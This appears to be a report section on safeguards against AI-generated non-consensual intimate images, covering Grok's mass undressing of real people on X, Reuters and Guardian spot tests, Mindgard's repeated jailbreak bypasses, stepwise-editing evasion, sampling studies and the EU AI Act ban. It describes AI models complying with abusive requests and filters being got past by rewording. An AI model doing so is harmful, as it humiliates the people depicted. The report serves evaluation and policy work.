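SafeEditor's rates are low partly because of how rejection was defined. The filters had one chance to accept a picture, while SafeEditor was counted as rejecting it only if it still did not accept the picture after three rounds of editing. If SafeEditor needlessly covered up a harmless nude statue and then accepted the result, the table would show no error, although the user would not get the picture they asked for. A fairer comparison would also count harmless pictures that SafeEditor changed unnecessarily.

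Over-refusal rates in such a table, including GuardT2I's low ones, mean little without the share of unsafe pictures that each method caught, because a filter that blocks almost nothing also raises few false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues compared the safety of SafeEditor with that of two methods that change the prompt before the generator uses it. They ran the comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with I2P and the 200 sexual prompts.

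| Method | Safe pictures | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 85.3% | 33.6 |
| PromptGuard | 96.9% | 25.1 |
| SAFREE | 93.8% | 32.3 |
| SafeEditor | 94.4% | 32.6 |

PromptGuard was the safest, but its pictures matched the prompts much less well. SafeEditor preserved most of the match to the prompts and cut the unsafe share of pictures by about three-fifths, from 14.7% to 5.7%. That is useful for an old model without other safeguards, but not enough for a public service with no other check. The two layers in OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 caught 96.1% of violations in standard mode, although that test used different prompts and judges.

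A service could combine the two approaches by repairing an image first and refusing to return it if a separate output check still flags it. This would take more computing time, since each round of repair runs another large model. A service can also intervene earlier, as OpenAI's thinking mode does, by rewriting the request into a harmless one before generating an image.

Repair works best when the user didn't want the unsafe content. Many I2P prompts, for example, don't ask for nudity but tend to produce it. Refusing is safer when the user does want the unsafe content, as when someone asks for a sexualised picture of a classmate, because a repair that preserves as much of the original as possible may return a picture that is no longer nude but still humiliating.

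## Spot tests and measurements of products in use

Once a product is on the market, reporters and outside researchers can examine what it produces in response to users' requests, rather than requests that researchers wrote to test filters in benchmarks. Grok is the best-documented case because much of its use on X is public.

### The Grok episode

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that xAI introduced a mode for adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's own website in August 2025. Grok also has a public account on X that replies when a user mentions it under a post. During December 2025, more and more users asked this account to undress people in photographs.

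On 29 December, X began offering users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds posted by Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

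*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported AI Forensics' finding that simple, direct requests were enough to produce the images. It also reported that a post from Grok's own account in early January admitted "lapses in safeguards". Because users did not have to get around any safeguard, the flood of images shows what happens without an effective block. It is weak evidence of how well a serious block would hold up, and the restrictions that followed are a better test of that.

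X introduced the restrictions in two stages. By 9 January, only paying subscribers could generate or edit pictures through the Grok account. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made pictures for free. Verified users made 22% of the account's pictures before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics complained that X had used the restriction to make money instead of removing the capability.

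On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. It also announced a location-based block where such pictures are illegal, according to PBS.

Both stages left gaps. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for the kind of swimwear named in X's announcement, but still produced pictures of women in similar clothing. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok in mid-January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The brief doesn't explain how the group chose these conversations, so the finding shows that Grok could still produce such content but doesn't establish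 how often people asked for it.

### The Reuters test

Reuters checked the new restrictions with a spot test, a small number of trial requests to a working product. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women, used the Grok chatbot rather than the public account on X. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026).

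The reporters told Grok invented stories in which the person in the photograph was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not agreed to the edit. This avoided harming an unwilling person but still gave Grok all the information it needed to refuse.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters story, reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round, from 14 to 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person.

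The second round took place on 27 and 28 January, after Reuters had asked xAI for comment. Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 requests, or 67%. The lower rate than in the first round could reflect a real improvement, but a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The requests also weren't independent, since the reporters sometimes asked for a more extreme picture after the first one. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies", and neither it nor X answered questions about any changes between the two rounds.

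Some of the failed requests may not have been refusals. Grok sometimes gave no response, returned a general error message, or drew a different person who appeared to be invented. Only seven of its replies described the request as inappropriate.

Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Companies could therefore already block requests like these in January 2026. But the test was easy because Reuters stated in its requests that the subject had not consented, which a real abuser has no reason to mention. Tests by Yang, Wu and colleagues showed that Google's and OpenAI's image editors react mainly to the wording of an instruction, so they may do worse when it doesn't mention the lack of consent.

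The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test can't show whether Grok's chatbot would have blocked those. A judge that checks only for nudity might have counted many of the 74 successful requests as safe.

### Repairs that did not hold

Spot tests of other products suggest that companies can quickly block one method of making these images but have trouble blocking similar methods. Mindgard, a British company that searches AI systems for security weaknesses, found on 1 January 2026 that ChatGPT could produce sexualised images of real people. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) records that it told OpenAI on 28 January and published the finding on 19 February. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. But in June, Mindgard showed the BBC a new image made by another method, according to a BBC article that MyJoyOnline republished.

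The same article reported that a different adversarial prompt made ChatGPT produce violent and sexual images of invented adults. OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but Mindgard found that slightly changed versions of the prompt still produced such images.

In July, Mindgard said that the technique also worked on Grok. The news site Axios reports in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* that Grok repeatedly refused when it tried the technique. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts could be true. If a prompt works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, there is a 60% chance that ten attempts will all be refused. Grok's developer did not comment, so it is unclear whether it had fixed anything.

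### Where the assistants draw the line

In October 2026, the Guardian tested what the filters treat as intimate by asking four assistants to remove the hijab from an AI-made picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini first refused, citing consent, but removed the hijab after the request was reworded, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). Anthropic's Claude, which cannot edit images, said it would not make such an edit.

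ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, but both ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a woman's dress. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) adds that ChatGPT justified the difference by saying that removing a dress would expose the body. After refusing, Grok offered to make a less explicit picture, which might show the woman in underwear. Such a picture of a real person made without her consent would still be NCII, so counting Grok's reply as a refusal would overstate how well its block works.

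Whether a picture of someone's uncovered head is intimate depends on the person. ChatGPT wrote later in the conversation that exposing the hair of someone who wears a hijab can seriously violate her privacy. A company could cover these cases by refusing to remove religious clothing from photographs of real people. Few honest users would lose much, though a woman could not use the tool to see herself without her own headscarf. The Guardian used an invented person, so its test does not show whether the assistants would have been stricter with a photograph of a real one.

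One successful request is enough to prove that a gap exists, so spot tests take little effort and are hard to dispute. But testers choose what to ask, and often report a technique because it worked. The 82% in the Reuters test is the success rate of the reporters' own requests, not of everything Grok's users tried that week. To measure how much abuse takes place, researchers have to sample what users produce.

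### Three estimates from the first weeks

Three groups sampled the Grok account's pictures around the turn of the year. AI Forensics, the first to publish, collected 20,000 images that the account had made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January (Bouchaud, 2026, *Grok Unleashed*). A Gemini model recorded whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked and whether the person wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

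The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that it believed Grok had made in 11 days. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualised with the help of AI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

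Conger and colleagues used a larger sample and a narrower category. One AI model picked out the pictures that contained women, another judged whether those pictures were sexual, and people reviewed a selection of the results.

| Source | Dates | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised men, women or children | 65% |
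| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised women | At least 41% |

The shares differ because the groups counted different things, but all three indicate a very large problem. The campaign group's share corresponds to about 3 million sexualised images and the newspaper's to 1.8 million. For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to a study cited by Conger and colleagues.

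Sampling error has little effect on the large totals. With 20,000 randomly chosen pictures, the margin of error on 65% is about 0.7 percentage points. Sampling error matters more for rare categories. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated a total of 23,338. Allowing for chance alone, the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

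A bigger uncertainty is how many of these pictures were NCII. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the original photographs or the requests. As The Independent notes, it could not tell which pictures were edits, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people shown had consented. Some of those people may not have been real. The 3 million is an estimate of all sexualised images, so the number of non-consensual ones must be lower.

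It is unlikely to be much lower, though. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies, someone other than the original poster called on Grok. These figures cover all uses of Grok, including harmless questions, so they don't directly apply to the sexualised pictures. But they fit the many reports of strangers altering women's photographs, and only 6% of the pictures showed public figures that the program recognised.

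### A sample of two million conversations

Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, came closer to measuring NCII itself, because they read the requests and compared the pictures before and after editing. X rejected their application for research access to its data under European law, so they set up ten accounts that loaded the public page of Grok's replies at random times each day and saved the latest 20 or so conversations.

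The researchers used this method to collect 2,039,067 conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026. It gives an approximately random sample of Grok's recent public activity. The researchers admit that it probably broke X's rules. Grok generated a picture in 51,477 of the conversations, and the pictures were still available in 50,041.

The team then used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to check whether the user in each of these conversations had explicitly asked for an intimate or sexualised image of a real person, and whether Grok's picture complied. The model flagged 2,643 cases as meeting both conditions. One researcher reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, which is 3.05% of 50,041. The team used only one reviewer to limit how many people had to look at disturbing pictures.

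In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding these gives 1,469 cases, or 2.94%. The gap between the two figures comes from how they treat consent and is not a margin of error. Sampling error alone is about 0.15 percentage points in either direction. The wording of a conversation can't establish consent, since a user can lie about being the person shown, and someone else can have permission to ask for an edit.

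To check the model, three researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, half flagged by the model and half not. Their agreement was substantial, at 0.73 for the request and 0.74 for Grok's compliance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model caught about 98% of the cases that most of the researchers identified. Most disagreements were about whether the person was real, whether the two pictures showed the same person, and what counts as intimate.

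The 98% figure is less reassuring than it looks because unflagged conversations made up half of the test but 95% of the full collection. If the model missed one real case in every 100 unflagged conversations, it missed about 470 in total, and the true rate was about 4%. The test included only 100 unflagged conversations, too few to rule this out. The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures could also include cases, especially if X removed some of the worst pictures. But even if all of them were NCII, the rate would rise only to 5.8%.

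The more important limitation for judging a filter is that the 3% excludes refused requests, because Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which Grok produced a picture. The figure would be the same whether Grok refused another 1,500 requests for such images, which would mean its block failed about half the time, or 150,000, which would mean it failed about 1% of the time.

Some of the refusals are probably in the same collection, among the nearly two million conversations without a picture. Searching those would give a rough failure rate for Grok's block, which nobody has yet published. The search would miss cases in which Grok didn't reply, as sometimes happened with Reuters, and everything that people do in the app or on the website, where the restrictions were weaker.

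### Who the users and targets were

A small group of users accounted for much of the abuse. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4% of everyone in the sample for whom Grok made a picture. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of all cases, and the nine most active users accounted for 20%.

This makes account suspensions look more useful than they would be if every case came from a different person. If X had detected each user's first case and suspended the account at once, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 images, or 45%, provided that nobody came back with a new account. Coming back would also have cost money, because only subscribers could make pictures by then. The other 839 cases were first offences within the sample, which only a block on the picture itself could have stopped. (Some of these users may have had earlier cases that the sample missed.)

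Most conversations, 86%, targeted one person. Of all the people targeted, 81% were feminine-presenting, a label that the model assigned correctly in 99.5% of a checked sample. The researchers also sorted the targets by their public role:

| Role | Share of targets |
|---|---|
| Content creators | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 22.7% |
| Other | 16.7% |
| Adult content creators | 6.2% |
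| Politicians | 5.3% |

These shares are much less reliable, because the model identified the role correctly only 52% of the time. It often confused private individuals with content creators, as did the human checkers. Fontana and colleagues consider their share of private individuals conservative. It could also be too high, but it is safe to conclude that the targets were not just celebrities.

The abuse was also spread over many people. The two public figures whom the model named most often appeared in only 28 conversations each, under 2% of the total. Blocking a list of famous names, or erasing famous faces from the model, would therefore have prevented only a modest part of this abuse.

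### Small edits that add up

Fontana and colleagues then used a language model to group the requests by the kind of change the user wanted. About 60% of the conversations included a request for more revealing clothing, 54% for a sexualised outfit, and 42% for the removal of clothing or more nudity. A fifth included a request to change the person's pose or the angle of view. Three-quarters of the conversations fell into at least two groups.

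So more than half of the cases involved no request to remove clothing or increase nudity. This is the best evidence so far that tests of erasure methods measure only part of the problem, because they mostly count exposed body parts.

The researchers describe much of the abuse as incremental, with users altering an ordinary photograph through a series of changes that may each look harmless on their own. Their figures on overlapping groups don't prove this, since one request can ask for several changes at once. But they also found follow-up requests in which users pushed Grok to go further than its last picture, much as the Reuters reporters did.

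Glukhov and colleagues argue that a user can assemble forbidden output from permitted parts, and stepwise editing is a practical example. It is easier to stop than the theory might suggest, because the steps usually build on one another in a single thread. A service could compare each new picture with both the original photograph and the previous version, and refuse once the total change sexualises the person. Fontana and colleagues recommend a check of this kind, covering the whole conversation and all attached pictures, before Grok posts anything. Users could try to get around this check by saving a picture and starting a new conversation, so the service would also have to recognise its own earlier output.

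### Whether the abuse declined

The figures of 65% for Grok's output in early January and 3% for the spring measure different things, so they don't show that sexualised images became less common. The 65% includes images of anyone in swimwear, with or without consent, while the 3% counts only cases with an explicit request for an intimate image of a real person. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell.

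AI Forensics provides a fairer comparison because it reported the same measure twice. The share of the account's pictures showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around New Year to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. This is strong evidence of a real change on X. The cause is less clear, since X announced its technical measures only on 14 January. Either the company had begun filtering pictures earlier, or the restriction to paying subscribers had already changed what people asked for, or both.

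The number of pictures probably fell as well. According to Bouchaud, at least a quarter of the posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December asked it for an image. Only 2.5% of conversations in the Delft sample produced one. Part of the gap could be refusals, because the first figure counts requests and the second counts pictures. Still, far fewer of Grok's public conversations ended with a picture, and the 3% is a share of this smaller number.

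Later reports support the same conclusion for X, but not for Grok as a whole. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a June 2026 investigation in which the magazine WIRED went through hundreds of public links to pictures and videos on Grok's website. It found dozens that were highly sexualised and non-consensual, including some of famous women. Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that fewer such images were appearing on X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the stricter rules, which is informal but fairly convincing evidence that the filters hindered them.

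WIRED checked only links that users had made public. Grok's website keeps creations private by default, so a fall in visible abuse could partly mean that people had moved there, where nobody else can count the abuse. The platforms removed the material after WIRED asked about it, but xAI and X did not comment.

xAI could answer the question from its own records, which should show how many requests it refuses and what its users make in private. It told Canada's privacy commissioner that it had added measures to stop users from altering clothing in photographs, along with further checks for abusive images on social media. The commissioner concluded that the company had not yet demonstrated that these safeguards work.

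## What the law now asks of safeguards

Under European law, companies are now also expected to be able to show that their safeguards work. A ban on AI systems that make NCII began to apply across the European Union on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, members voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for a package that included the ban. The package also postponed other parts of the Act, so the vote is a poor measure of support for the ban itself.

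### What the ban covers

The ban covers realistic pictures, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban does not cover cartoonish bodies, invented people, or realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible.

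The ban covers much less than NCII. If someone edits a photograph of a colleague to show her in underwear, the result is NCII, but the ban usually won't cover it. Many of the pictures Grok made around New Year were of this kind. A company could comply fully and still let its users produce a lot of abuse. Nudity detectors fit this ban fairly well.

The ban also exempts edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown, such as brightening an intimate picture. Tests in which an editing model only keeps nudity that was already in the picture, like the harder test of FLUX.1 Kontext, are therefore weak evidence of whether the model complies.

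A provider, meaning a company that puts an AI system on the market, can break the ban by offering a system intended for making such images, or by offering a general-purpose system that makes them easily and lacks proper safeguards. A system of the first kind can still be lawful, but under the regulation it should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

The ban also applies to "deployers", but they break it only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. The AI Act does not count people who use AI for purely personal reasons as deployers, so criminal law, rather than the ban, applies to a teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate.

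### The test for general-purpose systems

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the test for general-purpose systems in full. The table divides the test into four parts and adds the technical evidence each seems to require.

| Words of the test | Evidence that bears on them |
|---|---|
| "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" | Success rate of plain requests, repeated with different photographs and starting noise |
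| "without requiring significant technical modification" | Separate success rates with the filters on, with the filters removed and after fine-tuning |
| "reasonable and adequate" measures to "reliably prevent" the outcome | Success rate of known bypasses, results of comparable systems, and over-refusal |
| "correct observed or reported misuse" | Time from report to repair, and success rate of similar bypasses afterwards |

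A generator without any filters can pass this test if it cannot draw a realistic naked body. A generator that draws naked bodies well can also pass if its safeguards are good enough.

### Foreseeable and reproducible

After the Grok episode, no developer of a photo editor could plausibly call this misuse unforeseeable. "Reproducible" is harder to interpret because the regulation sets no numerical threshold. If a plain request succeeds once in 100 tries on average, someone who keeps repeating it will probably get a picture but can't count on any particular try. A regulator could call that reproducible or not. Calling it reproducible makes more sense for NCII, since an abuser may need only one picture, but that reading would cover nearly every capable generator, so the legal outcome would depend on the safeguards.

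Some cases are clear under either reading. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of the nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman on a plain request. Only 3% of tools had any moderation.

### Significant technical modification

A block has to withstand reworded requests and cropped photographs, because neither modifies the system. Fine-tuning on nude pictures changes the weights and takes some skill, so it probably counts as a significant modification. If so, the law does not require a block to survive deliberate retraining, and nobody has shown that one can when the attacker is determined.

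Leaving out a filter falls in between. For some open-weight models, this means changing a few lines of code. If regulators consider that change insignificant, a developer that releases such a model can comply only through the training data and the weights. If they consider it significant, the developer could comply by including an output checker that almost anyone can switch off, which would make the requirement nearly meaningless for open-weight models.

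It also matters whose effort counts, because people who download weights that someone else has retrained modify nothing themselves.

### Reasonable, adequate and reliable

The regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a European law, define "adequate" safeguards as ones that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. The safeguards must address known and foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways around them. So "reliably prevent" in the test does not mean that a safeguard may never fail.

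For hosted systems, regulators can compare competing products. A gap like the one Reuters found between Grok and its three competitors would be strong evidence that a provider is behind the state of the art, although the ban may not have covered many of the images Grok produced in that test.

The comparison is harder for open-weight models. The recitals list data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. They do not mention concept erasure, but the list is not exhaustive. Because erasure has worked less well on newer models, a developer could use the best published method for its model and still not reduce the likelihood enough.

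How much reduction is "sufficient" remains open. Regulators could reasonably expect a lower failure rate from a larger service, because the same rate would let through more forbidden images.

Safeguards also have to be "reasonable", so over-refusal matters too. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper from European digital rights groups, warns that the ban could lead companies to filter too much and restrict lawful adult content, sex workers and sexual health information. The penalties encourage this, because a provider that blocks too little risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while the ban has no penalty for blocking too much. Refusing all realistic nudity is probably the cheapest way to comply, even though the law doesn't prohibit nude pictures of invented people.

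### Correcting misuse

A provider must also act when it observes misuse or someone reports it. The regulation suggests that companies that keep control of their systems, for example by offering them through a website, could monitor misuse within the limits of privacy law. Blocking the exact request in a report may not be enough, as Mindgard's repeated bypasses of ChatGPT showed. A regulator should therefore test variants of the reported bypass after the provider fixes it.

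For open-weight models, the regulation requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the model. A developer can publish a safer version and stop distributing the old one, but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how it applies. The public can comment on them until 8 January 2027, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies therefore have to comply before the guidance is final.

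### Who answers for a jailbreak

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) set out AlgorithmWatch's position in *Addition to the AI Act*, before lawmakers had agreed on the final text. They supported a ban but argued that nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard. They said that only providers and deployers without adequate safeguards should be liable, and that a system whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass should stay legal. EDRi and its partners, including AlgorithmWatch, likewise argue that a provider should not be liable just because someone can jailbreak a general-purpose system (bypass its safeguards) or adapt it.

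Supporters of the ban say that acting after the abuse has happened is too late. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led the Parliament's work on the law, said that Europe was now stopping the abuse "at source", as Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough".

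For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. They found manipulated images still online for only eight, but another 22 had pages that placed a link to an AI generation tool beside their portrait or biography. The researchers want regulators to measure success by how much abuse they prevent, not by how much content they remove.

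The two sides disagree less than they appear to. AlgorithmWatch also wants the strictest possible safeguards, both in the models and in the handling of requests, with regular tests. It even asked for general-purpose tools to obtain consent before editing pictures of real people, with exceptions for art and satire. The final law calls for proof of consent only from systems intended to make intimate images.

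The final text mostly adopts AlgorithmWatch's position on liability, but with a different threshold. AlgorithmWatch would excuse a provider if a bypass takes considerable effort, while the law's test is whether it takes significant technical modification. A researcher may need weeks to find an unusual prompt that bypasses a safeguard, but using that prompt involves no technical modification. Once somebody posts it on a forum, using it also takes no effort. The sensible approach is to judge a provider by what it could have foreseen before the bypass became known and by how quickly it responds afterwards.

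AlgorithmWatch is right that no useful filter is guaranteed to work. But a provider can't blame jailbreaks when simple, direct requests are enough to produce non-consensual intimate images, as they were in the Grok episode.

### Models with their safeguards removed

AlgorithmWatch also proposed that anyone who builds a product on an open model and removes its safeguards should be responsible for the result, instead of the original developer. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that the new rules work this way. The modified version counts as a new system, and the person who removed the safeguards is liable for it. A deployer who gets around safeguards to make the forbidden images also breaks the ban.

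This division is fair to developers who took precautions, and it doesn't make them liable for every possible misuse. AlgorithmWatch fears that such liability would hold back open research and leave the market to a few large companies. However, the rule is only useful if authorities can find the person who modified the model, and someone who shares altered weights under a false name is unlikely to be fined. Shultz and colleagues therefore want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models more fully.

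It is also unclear how far the ban applies to the original developers. It covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model on its own as a component of a system. A developer that publishes weights without an app might argue that it has not put a system on the market. But the recitals mention open-source releases when they discuss corrections, which suggests that lawmakers expected the ban to cover at least some of these releases.

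### Enforcement and testing

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and the Commission also supervises systems embedded in very large platforms. National authorities handle most other cases. While lawmakers were completing the text, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not yet fully defined how this would work in practice (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

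Individuals can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court, so judges may decide what "adequate" means. In the United States, xAI has challenged Minnesota's law on nudification.

The hardest targets are "nudifiers", websites and apps that offer to undress people in uploaded photographs. Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. A site with an annual turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000.

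*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The Commission has begun with the companies that help people find such services, asking Google, Apple and Meta under the Digital Services Act what they do to keep nudifiers out of their app stores, search results and social networks. The Act regulates platforms and search engines but, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains, does not cover nudifier apps themselves.

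The nudifier sites' main safeguard seems to be a box that users tick to confirm consent. To avoid harming anyone, Mantzarlis tested ten sites with an AI-made picture of a nonexistent person. None rejected it because of its content, and six returned a nude image. But the ban protects only real people, so a site's operator could claim that the site would have refused a photograph of one.

Mantzarlis therefore suggests giving regulators full access to how these sites process pictures, or creating a legal safe harbour for tests that use donated photographs of real people. Donated photographs would also work for testing general-purpose systems. If the people in them have explicitly agreed to the test, the resulting images are consensual. The tester can then withhold any mention of this agreement from the system to check whether it refuses when it has not been told of consent.
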